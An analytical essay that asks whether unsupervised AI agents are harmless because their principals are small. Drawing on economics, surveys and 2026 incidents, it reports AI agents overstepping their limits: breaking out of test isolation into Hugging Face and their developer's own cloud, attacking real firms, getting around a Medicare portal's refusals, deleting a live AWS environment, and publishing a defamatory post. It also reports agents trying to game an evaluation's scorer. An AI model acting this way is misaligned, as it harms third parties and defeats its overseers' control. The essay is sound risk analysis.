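# How far an AI agent's reach is limited by the resources of the person or firm it acts for

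## The argument and its terms

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. It might run programs, send email, publish web pages or make payments. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, a term lawyers and economists already used for anyone who appoints someone else to act for them. Some principals approve every step their agents take, while others leave an agent running for days and check on it when something breaks.

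One argument for optimism about AI risk is that the least supervised agents are also the weakest. On this view, hobbyists and startups give agents the most freedom but have little money, computing power or influence to give them, while banks and hospitals, whose agents could do a great deal of damage, watch them closely.

### A hobbyist's agent

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The change answered a request labelled as suitable for newcomers and promised a minor gain in speed (Willison 2026). Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it. The project had been struggling with a flood of poor AI-written contributions and now requires a human who can show that they understand the new code. Shambaugh calls the refusal routine in his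 account, which appears in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written attacking him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously a few days later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software without help. He apologised and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it went out. He had run the agent on OpenClaw, free software that keeps an AI agent working on the user's own machine. The agent had its own accounts and its own virtual machine, a simulated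 computer isolated from his real one. He switched between models from several providers, so that no single company saw everything the agent did. Shambaugh noted, in a follow-up that Longterm Wiki reproduces, that the operator did not explain why he left the agent running for six days after the attack.

Suppose an operator like this one allows his agent 50 dollars a month (an invented figure) and then stops paying attention. At worst, the agent could pester strangers, publish lies about them and wreck whatever is on its virtual machine, but it could not hire staff or rent a data centre. The optimistic argument rests on this intuition, and the Rathbun case seems to support it, since the main victim was one man and the harm was to his reputation.

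But the agent's request would have given it a reach far beyond its budget. People download matplotlib about 130 million times a month. Had Shambaugh accepted the change, those downloads would have included code written by a hobbyist's unsupervised agent, at no extra cost to the hobbyist. The change itself looks harmless, but a volunteer's judgement kept it out, and the operator's budget played no part.

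### Delegation, reach and power

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, defines delegation as a series of decisions about who does what that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. It lists features on which delegated tasks differ, including the resources a task requires, such as computing, tools, permission to use data, and human skills, and its reversibility, meaning how far anyone can undo its effects. Delegation becomes reckless when a principal gives an agent wide freedom to act with little supervision and few limits on its access.

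An agent's resources include money, computing power, access and standing. Access means the accounts, files and machines that the agent can use. Standing is the identity, reputation and legal status that make others willing to deal with an actor. A principal can be poor in one of these and rich in another, so calling a principal "small" is ambiguous. An agent's reach is the set of things it can bring about given its abilities and the resources open to it. Shambaugh is an unpaid volunteer, yet he can approve changes to code that an enormous number of people run. An agent acting with his permissions would have a very long reach despite a tiny budget.

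The rest of the argument depends on a distinction that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw between capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when it has the means, and power is "the ability to modify one's environment". A model is equally capable behind a hobbyist's account and behind the control desk of an electricity grid, but it has far more power at the control desk. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "power" a little differently, for whatever helps many sorts of agent pursue many sorts of goal. In his sense, money and access are themselves power, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor treat them as what turns capability into power.

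### Limits that lie outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, which brought great changes over decades. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they disagree with people who fear a superintelligent AI about what happens next. Those people fear that rising capability will bring rising power, and that rising power will lead to loss of human control. The most fearful doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, the attempt to make such a system's aims match human ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

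Much of their toolkit comes from ordinary engineering. It includes the principle of least privilege, from computer security, which gives each actor only the access its task requires, as well as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. They also expect access to widen in steps, because an organisation will want to see a system perform reliably at low stakes before trusting it with high ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. A robot that took this literally might ignore traffic laws or try to steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of something important.

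In September 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated the thesis in a guide in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, external to the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own technical design. They say this holds even under recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because the external bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI would remain. A footnote concedes that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. In 2026 they applied the argument to policy in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay on the downsides of such intervention, which the Berkman Klein Center summarises in a notice. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*,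 by the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, rejects six of their theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

An agent's reach can be written as *f*(*c*, *r*), where *c* is its capability and *r* the resources open to it. The claim about external limits is that, for any fixed *r*, reach stays under some ceiling however large *c* becomes. For example, there is a limit to what an agent can do with 50 dollars, however capable it is. Someone could accept this and still worry, because *r* may not be fixed. If a more capable agent is better at getting resources, then *r* rises with *c*, and so does the ceiling.

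The idea that trust grows step by step describes organisations. A hobbyist can skip the steps and hand over everything he has on the first day. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this gap and name two ways a single deployer's carelessness might end in catastrophe. A company might be so big that its failure would bring down many others, as could happen if one agent controlled almost every consumer device. Or a "relatively inconspicuous deployer" might lose control of an agent that escapes and copies itself. They reply to the second worry mainly by arguing that the defences already needed against malicious users, such as hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity, also work against a runaway agent.

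Narayanan put it more strongly in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra. He said that people should assume every model will be capable of escape and self-reproduction, and that safety should not rely on these being hard. His argument therefore depends on the world's defences and does not require hobbyists to be poor. The view that their lack of money makes the world safer is a separate claim that goes beyond his argument.

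### Why the careful have more to lose

The journalist Timothy Lee supplies much of the support for that extra claim. In *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (Understanding AI, 2025), he argued that organisations can supervise AI agents with much the same methods they use on employees. Each company decides how much review to do by weighing programmers' time against the damage a mistake could do. A video game startup might skip formal code review, while a large hospital system might want months of testing before it changes its software.

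Review is worth doing when it costs less than the loss a fault would cause multiplied by the chance that the review catches it. In a hypothetical case where a review costs 500 dollars and catches a serious fault one time in a hundred, it is worth doing only if the fault would cost more than 50,000 dollars. The hospital's loss would be far above that amount. The startup's may well be below it, and the hobbyist's almost certainly is.

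Lee used this to answer a worry that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others raised in 2024, that competition would force companies to cut back on human checking of AI decisions. He replied that in finance, health care or aviation, extra speed matters little compared with the regulatory and reputational consequences of a serious error. Many firms in these industries could already move faster with less oversight but choose not to. Review also slows the work less than one might expect. An agent may some day draw up a factory blueprint in five minutes, but the factory will still take months or years to build, so a month spent checking the blueprint adds relatively little to the total time.

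Lee's own experience as a user points the other way. While he was testing Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it kept asking permission to run commands that he often did not understand. He got tired of this and gave it blanket permission for many common ones. He was still protected because the agent could reach only the files in its working directory. A reader commenting on the article objected that such limits hold only until an agent is capable enough to hack its way out. Lee does not expect superintelligence, and he acknowledges that some organisations will supervise their agents badly.

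In Lee's trade-off, only the decision-maker's own loss matters. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that garment factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies all neglected safety as long as other people bore the losses from accidents. An anonymous hobbyist is in a similar position. Rathbun's operator could leave his agent running for six more days because the harm fell on Shambaugh. So the reasoning that explains why small actors delegate boldly puts no limit on the harm they can do to others. Any limit has to come from their lack of resources.

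### The argument stated in full

The resource argument below combines the positions of Narayanan and Kapoor with that of Lee, none of whom states it in full. The premise about inherited resources has been added to connect them.

1. The principals who delegate most recklessly are small.
2. An agent has only the resources that its principal has.
3. Serious harm takes more resources than a small principal has.
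4. Therefore recklessly delegated agents cannot do serious harm.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold without exception. But the most that anyone could hope to show is that reckless principals are mostly small, and the conclusion does not follow from that. If there were a hundred thousand reckless hobbyists and one reckless bank, nearly all the reckless principals would be small, but the bank's agent could still do serious harm. Cotra made a related point to Narayanan about the pace of adoption. She said that the most cautious adopters determine when AI will have spread everywhere, but that her concern is where the first explosive consequences will appear, and regulators and cautious customers do not delay harmful uses.

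The premise about serious harm is more secure for some harms than for others. Bales finds that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting that speculative. A hobbyist's agent on 50 dollars a month is far from that powerful. The premise is weaker for lesser harms, because some irreversible acts are cheap. Tomašev and colleagues give three examples of irreversible acts: executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider. The email costs almost nothing to send, and the post about Shambaugh cost almost nothing to publish. The premise also covers only one agent at a time, although many small agents might do together what none could do alone.

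In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan discussed agents that work reliably but cost too much to be practical, and said he did not expect cost barriers to "remain significant for long". If he is right, a fixed budget will buy more work and more capable work, and the amount of money that counts as harmless will shrink.

### Where an agent's resources come from

The premise that an agent has only what its principal has is the easiest to get wrong, because it sounds like a truism. An employee can spend more than his own savings if his employer trusts him with the company card, and a burglar can drive off in a car he could never afford. The full account for an agent, over any period, is:

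**resources open to the agent = what its principal owns + what the agent earns + what others lend it + what it takes**

The sum is true by definition, so long as lending includes gifts and every kind of permission. It makes sense for only one kind of resource at a time, since dollars and passwords cannot be added together. The first term is a maximum, because a prudent principal hands over only part of what he owns. Rathbun's operator, for example, kept his personal data off the agent's machine.

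The resource argument holds only if the last three terms stay small, and the principal's wealth does not determine any of them. Earnings depend on whether anyone will pay for what the agent offers. Narayanan doubts that an AI could count on running a successful company, because success depends on having an edge over competitors, who could use the same AI. But if an agent turns a profit, it can reinvest the money. Fifty dollars that doubled every month would grow to a little over 200,000 dollars after a year. Such growth is unlikely, but a small starting budget does not guarantee a small later one.

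Whether an agent can borrow resources depends on other people's trust or inattention. How much it can steal depends on how well others guard their systems. Greater capability could matter most for theft, because a stolen password gives the same access no matter whose agent stole it.

Lending already played a part in the Rathbun case. The operator supplied a virtual machine and access to some models. The blog post was on GitHub's web hosting, which is free to anyone with an account. The agent could reach the post's target, a maintainer, only because his project accepts proposals from strangers.

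## Whether the boldest delegators are the smallest

The resource argument starts from the claim that the principals who delegate most recklessly are small. There are good reasons to expect this, and the best known comes from the economics of accidents and is decades older than AI agents.

### People who cannot pay

Lawyers call a person "judgment proof" if he is too poor to pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains how this affects safety. Liability encourages care by making people pay for the harm they do to others, but a court cannot collect more than a person owns. Someone who might do more harm than he could pay for therefore bears only part of the expected loss and takes too little care.

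Let *x* be what a person spends on care and *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. Let *h* be the harm to the victim and *y* the person's wealth. The best level of care for everyone together minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A person who must pay for any harm he causes will instead minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) · min(*h*, *y*), because he never pays more than *y*. The two sums are the same if his wealth covers the harm. Otherwise he spends too little on care, and the poorer he is, the less he spends.

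In an invented example, an unreviewed agent has a 2% chance of doing $100,000 of damage to a stranger, and a $500 review would cut that chance to 1%. The review prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. A firm with a billion dollars would do it because the firm would have to pay for the damage in full. A hobbyist with only $1,000 can lose no more than that, so the review would save him an expected $10, and he skips it. He would gain from the review only if he owned more than $50,000.

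A negligence rule narrows the gap because a person who took reasonable care owes nothing even if harm follows, so the review would remove the hobbyist's whole liability. He now compares 500 dollars with 2% of his wealth, which makes the review worthwhile once he owns 25,000 dollars. With 1,000 dollars he still skips it. An insurer could require careful supervision, but he has little reason to buy a policy that would mostly cover losses he could not pay himself. If nobody can identify him, as with the operator of MJ Rathbun, he can act as though his wealth were zero.

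This is a good explanation of why small actors might be reckless, but it creates a difficulty for the resource argument because it applies only where the possible harm exceeds the person's wealth. If a hobbyist with 1,000 dollars could do at most 1,000 dollars of damage, he would bear the whole loss and have as much reason to be careful as anyone else. So the theory supports the first premise only if small actors can do harm out of proportion to their means. The third premise, that serious harm takes more resources than they have, can still be true, because 100,000 dollars of damage is far from a catastrophe, but it can no longer be justified by assuming that harm is roughly proportional to wealth.

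Large firms can be judgment proof too if the possible harm is large enough. Liability gives a firm worth a billion dollars no more reason to guard against a hundred-billion-dollar disaster than against a one-billion-dollar one.

### Pressures on large organisations

Large firms also have things to lose outside court. Lee mentioned regulators and reputation, but insurers can penalise a careless firm too, by raising its premiums. A hobbyist usually has no licence, insurance policy or customers to lose.

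There is some evidence that these pressures work. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 interviews from March and April 2026 with senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, cars, banking, energy and government. Several of the safety-critical organisations deliberately limit AI to completing code locally, inside components that people have defined. A retail bank requires a human in the loop for every AI system, and its engineering lead accepted the resulting delays in exchange for lower risk. In defence surveillance, export-control law determines where the AI hardware may be located, and national law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions.

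In these interviews, though, the divide in delegation is between regulated and unregulated work, which doesn't match the divide between large and small firms. A small maker of medical devices might well face more regulatory pressure than a large software company. Companies that sell business software have no outside regulator for their use of AI, so they write their own rules. They tend to give agents wide authority over coding but generally little inside the finished product.

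One interviewee runs digital services for a national government, which process the personal data of millions of citizens. About 94% of the development staff use generative AI every day, and agents help to write requirements, code and tests. He compared the situation to a "wild west" because there was no AI policy to follow, but his team had set its own strict rule that the model never receives raw personal data. This large organisation is hard to place on a single scale from careful to reckless, because it has loose rules but one very good safeguard.

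Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, not to represent any population. They generally heard from one person per organisation and interviewed no hobbyists. Their study makes the expected pattern believable for regulated industries, but it cannot show how common it is.

### How much freedom users give

Anthropic has some of the best data on what people let agents do because it can observe how customers use Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all the agent's actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

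All the users in this comparison signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. That pace suggests a professional programmer more than a hobbyist. Anthropic has since said that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Anthropic does not break the approval figures down by customer size, so these heavy users might work alone or at a multinational. Boldness in these data rises with experience, which is a poor proxy for small size.

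Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.) Anthropic thinks experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary, but acknowledges that they may also have been giving the agent harder tasks.

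There is one hint that hobbyists are bolder. Turn length at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it may have fallen because people returned from the holidays and swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work. If so, they had been leaving agents alone for longer on their hobbies, as the resource argument would predict. But this is a guess about the very longest turns, and the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. Anthropic also offers another explanation, that its user base had doubled.

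Anthropic sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, that 73% had a human involved in some way, and that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true level of oversight is probably lower. The sample also counts actions instead of customers, so the 20% without a visible safeguard could come from thousands of hobbyists or from a few big companies with busy agents.

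Automatic approval is also an unreliable sign of recklessness, because approval by hand may involve very little supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated checker, which reviews each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had less to lose in an artificial environment than with their own files. Even so, the gap is large enough to make approving every step by hand a weak measure of care.

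Using the mode that skips permission checks altogether may be a better sign of recklessness. Anthropic says that 25% of interactive sessions start in this mode, but again gives no figures by customer size. Even this mode can be safe if the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot damage anything important.

The product's settings treat small and large customers differently. Automated checking became the default on the individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Anthropic left it off by default for enterprise customers at first, to give their administrators time to review the change. A hobbyist has no administrator to do this for him. But an administrator can also make automated checking the default for a whole firm at once, as Garner Health did for all 550 of its employees.

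### Differences between people

In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 developers to rate how much autonomy they gave coding agents in 11 kinds of work, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between kinds of work for only 2.1%. The other 70.3% could reflect how each developer varies autonomy from task to task, unmeasured factors, or error.

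So knowing who is using an agent helps more than knowing what the agent is doing, at least among these kinds of programming work. But the calculation shows only that one person's answers tend to resemble each other, not whether the cause is wealth, employer, experience or temperament. Of the respondents, 43.3% answered as industry developers or interns and 32.5% as freelance or independent developers, but the calculation does not separate the two groups. In any case, a poor freelancer may be working on a bank's code.

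Wu and colleagues also came closer than Anthropic to measuring recklessness. They asked about seven kinds of agent action, including reading secret files and running destructive commands, and 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind without close review. Developers who gave agents more autonomy did not make up for it with more safeguards. The researchers compared autonomy in each kind of work with each safeguard, 110 pairs in all, and found no significant link. Greater autonomy went with more approvals without close review in 48 of 77 comparisons. Developers who were aware of security or privacy incidents also approved actions without close review more often than those who were not.

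About half the respondents, 49.3%, worked on projects involving sensitive data. Since this share and the 64% add up to more than 100%, at least two dozen of the 203 respondents must belong to both groups. Those developers may still be careful on the sensitive projects and careless elsewhere. The survey also has weaknesses. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a paid research panel, kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out poor ones, and relied on self-reported habits.

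*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison by employer size. It studied how software practitioners decide whether to grant an agent permission, using interviews with 18 people and a survey of another 115. Thirteen interviewees worked for organisations with more than 500 people, four for medium-sized ones and one for a startup. The survey did not ask about employer size, so any comparison between startups and large firms would rest on one startup employee. The study found that scrutiny depended on trust in the agent, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. This fits Lee's view that people review more when more is at stake, but it could be equally true of a programmer at a startup and one at a hospital.

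### Adoption is a different question

Other studies compare large and small, but they measure who uses agents. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files and credits attached to changes. In February 2026 they found traces in 22.2% of projects and estimated that the true figure could be as high as 28.66%, because users can hide the evidence.

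Larger projects were more likely to contain agent files. Of the tenth of projects with the most code, 15.91% had them, compared with 6.94% of the tenth with the least. Younger projects were also more likely to have them, with 26.37% of the youngest tenth doing so compared with 7.96% of the oldest. A startup's code is usually young, so this gives some support to the idea that startups adopt agents eagerly. But a project can have the files without relying heavily on agents, and when Robbes and colleagues looked at the share of changes made with an agent's help, the pattern across project sizes contrasted with the one for files.

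Project size is a poor guide to the size of the principal, since volunteers maintain large projects such as matplotlib. Robbes and colleagues left out projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) or fewer than 5,000 lines of code. This made sense for studying serious software, but it excluded the vast majority of repositories, presumably including most hobbyists' experiments. Some agents' configuration files record which actions an agent may take without asking, so researchers could use them to measure permissions across many projects. Robbes and colleagues measured only the number and length of the files and how often people changed them.

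Among companies, the large ones are ahead in scaling AI agents. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey published in August (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with revenue above a billion dollars said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. For software coding agents, the figures were 31% at larger enterprises and about two in ten overall.

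IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a survey that drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, with 36% of respondents working for billion-dollar organisations. "Smaller" therefore includes both a three-person startup and a company with 900 million dollars in revenue. Hobbyists do not appear as a group, and managers may not know about agents that staff use without approval.

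A firm that scales agents may supervise every one of them closely, so these figures do not show that large firms are reckless. But when more large firms scale agents, more of them have the chance to be reckless. If the same fraction of firms that scale agents were careless in both years, the rise from 27% to 40% would mean about 50% more careless large firms.

None of these studies measures how recklessness varies with the size of the principal. To do that, someone would have to record what an agent may do without asking, how closely anyone watches it, what it can reach, and what its principal owns. Anthropic has partly measured permissions and oversight, and McKinsey has a rough measure of what principals own, but for different people. It is plausible that small principals are the most reckless, but nobody has yet shown whether they are.

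### What the correlation would prove

Suppose that it is true, and strongly so. The following figures are hypothetical.

| | Hobbyists | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who delegate recklessly | 30% | 1% |
| Reckless principals | 30,000 | 10 |
| Resources of each | 1,000 dollars | 1 billion dollars |
| Total resources of the reckless | 30 million dollars | 10 billion dollars |

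In this example, a hobbyist is 30 times as likely to be reckless as a large firm, and hobbyists make up more than 99.9% of reckless principals. But the ten reckless firms together hold over 300 times as much money as the 30,000 reckless hobbyists. The two groups would hold equal amounts only if the share of large firms that are reckless fell to 0.003%, or about one in 33,000. The gap between individual agents is larger still, since a firm's agent could have a million times as much money behind it as a hobbyist's.

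The table treats a firm as one decision-maker. If boldness depends largely on the individual, as the survey by Wu and colleagues suggests, a firm with more developers is more likely to include a reckless one. If each of 200 developers has an independent 1% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An administrator can reduce this risk a great deal by blocking the dangerous settings for everybody. But then the developers' choices are no longer independent, and a bad decision by the administrator would affect all 200.

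The best objection to the table is that a reckless firm rarely gives an agent everything it owns. A careless team might expose one database or cloud account, while a careless hobbyist might expose all he has. But even if each of the ten firms exposed only 0.3% of its resources, or 3 million dollars, together they would expose as much as all 30,000 hobbyists.

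## Large organisations that delegate carelessly

A firm can put everything it owns within one delegate's reach without deciding to. Barings, a London merchant bank more than two centuries old, did this in the 1990s. Nick Leeson ran its futures office in Singapore, where he controlled both the trading and the back office that recorded the trades. He bet heavily on the Japanese stock market and hid his losses in an account meant for correcting errors, while his employers thought he was making almost riskless profits from small price differences between exchanges. When the exchange demanded more money to cover his positions, the bank's head office in London sent it. By the end of February 1995 he had lost £827 million, more than the bank's entire capital, and the Dutch group ING bought Barings for one pound.

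Leeson was not rich, but his own wealth did not limit how much he could lose. Barings had regulators, auditors and a reputation to protect, all of which are supposed to keep large firms careful. An internal audit in 1994 recommended taking control of the back office away from him, but he kept it.

AI agents working for several large organisations have done things that nobody authorised, though no AI agent has yet ruined a bank. The best documented case is also the most serious.

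### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure its models at full strength, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber work and relied on keeping the agents off the internet. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells to the public.

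Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. OpenAI had not meant them to discuss anything. Researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, joined the attack on Hugging Face.

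The two accounts differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already worked out the answers it would accept, but they expected it to also check whether their records showed honest work. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

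OpenAI supplied the model, the computing power and a great deal of time, and it allowed some agents far more reasoning than its commercial products offer. As a hint of the scale, METR used about 400,000 dollars' worth of free OpenAI credits for its analysis and experiments, enough to cover the hobbyist's 50 dollars a month for more than 660 years. The number of agents also mattered. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk.

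At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers that work as one). They also used accounts belonging to members of the public whose credentials had leaked online. OpenAI owned none of this, so it all belongs to the last term of the sum in the first section, what the agent takes.

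On 19 July, some of the agents also took resources from their own principal, OpenAI. They gained full control of a cluster in its cloud and obtained login tokens for the service where it stores its secrets. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products, but the incident weakens the objection that a careless firm exposes only a small part of what it owns. That objection assumes an agent will stay within the part it was given.

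OpenAI's own timeline suggests that it was careless, although it did try to isolate the agents and they got out through flaws that nobody knew about. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), agents were already hijacking Hugging Face accounts and probing the site that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had seized administrator control of an internal system, and they took it offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, agents were back on the internet the next day, and the break-in began on 11 July.

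Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. As with the audit at Barings, somebody had noticed the problem in time. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling the agents "rogue" and want investigators to examine the environment the company designed and the decisions its managers made. The decision to restart the tests on 7 July supports their case.

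### Other tests that reached real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access. In six of them, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and the earliest incident was in April.

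Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it realised the company was real. Opus 4.7 also realised that its target was real, but carried on.

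These incidents had little to do with a large budget. The attacks used basic techniques, and at one point Mythos 5 tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, failed, and found a free service that did not need one. Anthropic supplied a strong model without the safeguards it puts on the versions it sells, and it says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. If so, Anthropic's controls, rather than a lack of money, would have made it hard for a hobbyist with an ordinary account to repeat the incidents.

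The third case began with a research task, not a hacking exercise. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines in Australia when it tried to use a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent got in anyway. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The resources behind the agent were an unreleased model and an internet connection. The burden fell mainly on the Australian government, which set up a task force, began a forensic investigation and decided to move the portal's data to a better-protected platform.

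Google may have had a similar incident. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news item about the Medicare case, reports that Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. It calls this the first known case of its kind, which conflicts with Anthropic's incident in April, and it does not name the companies or describe the damage. The report is weak evidence because it is a single paragraph in a secondary source.

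### An outage at Amazon

AI laboratories are unusual examples of large firms because they had given most of these agents work that included attacking computer systems. Amazon is a more ordinary example. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that in mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, let the company's coding agent Kiro change a live system without human intervention. Four people familiar with the matter said the agent decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment. This caused a 13-hour interruption, in parts of mainland China, to a tool that shows customers what they are spending. Staff also described an earlier outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools.

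Amazon disputed the Financial Times's report. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It added that the outage had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. When the newspaper later connected AI-written code to failures on the shopping site, Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a team's mistake spread further than it should have. The cloud-computing commentator Corey Quinn was unimpressed, writing in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (2026) that Amazon had moved from "informing" to "coping".

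The two sides disagree about blame but agree that somebody at Amazon had wider permissions than the job required. Amazon is probably right that a person with those permissions could have done the same damage. If so, the permissions set the limit on the damage, and a large firm has many powerful permissions to hand out. Amazon had approved this agent, unlike those that employees bring to work on their own. It was also encouraging staff to use such tools, with a reported goal of having 80% of its developers use AI for coding every week. The damage was small, but a senior employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

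### What large organisations can do afterwards

A defender of the resource argument can accept these cases and reply that large organisations are also best able to clean up. They can find out what their agents did, tell the victims, stop the work and pay for the damage. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations as soon as it saw signs of a problem, on the day it began its review. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, let his agent keep running after its attack.

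The laboratories have spent heavily on finding other incidents. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI is searching through about 50 petabytes of data. The search uses around 7,000 specialised chips and costs more than half a million dollars a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, so a hobbyist could not pay for even an hour of it. Anthropic also searched for incidents, and neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed the intrusion.

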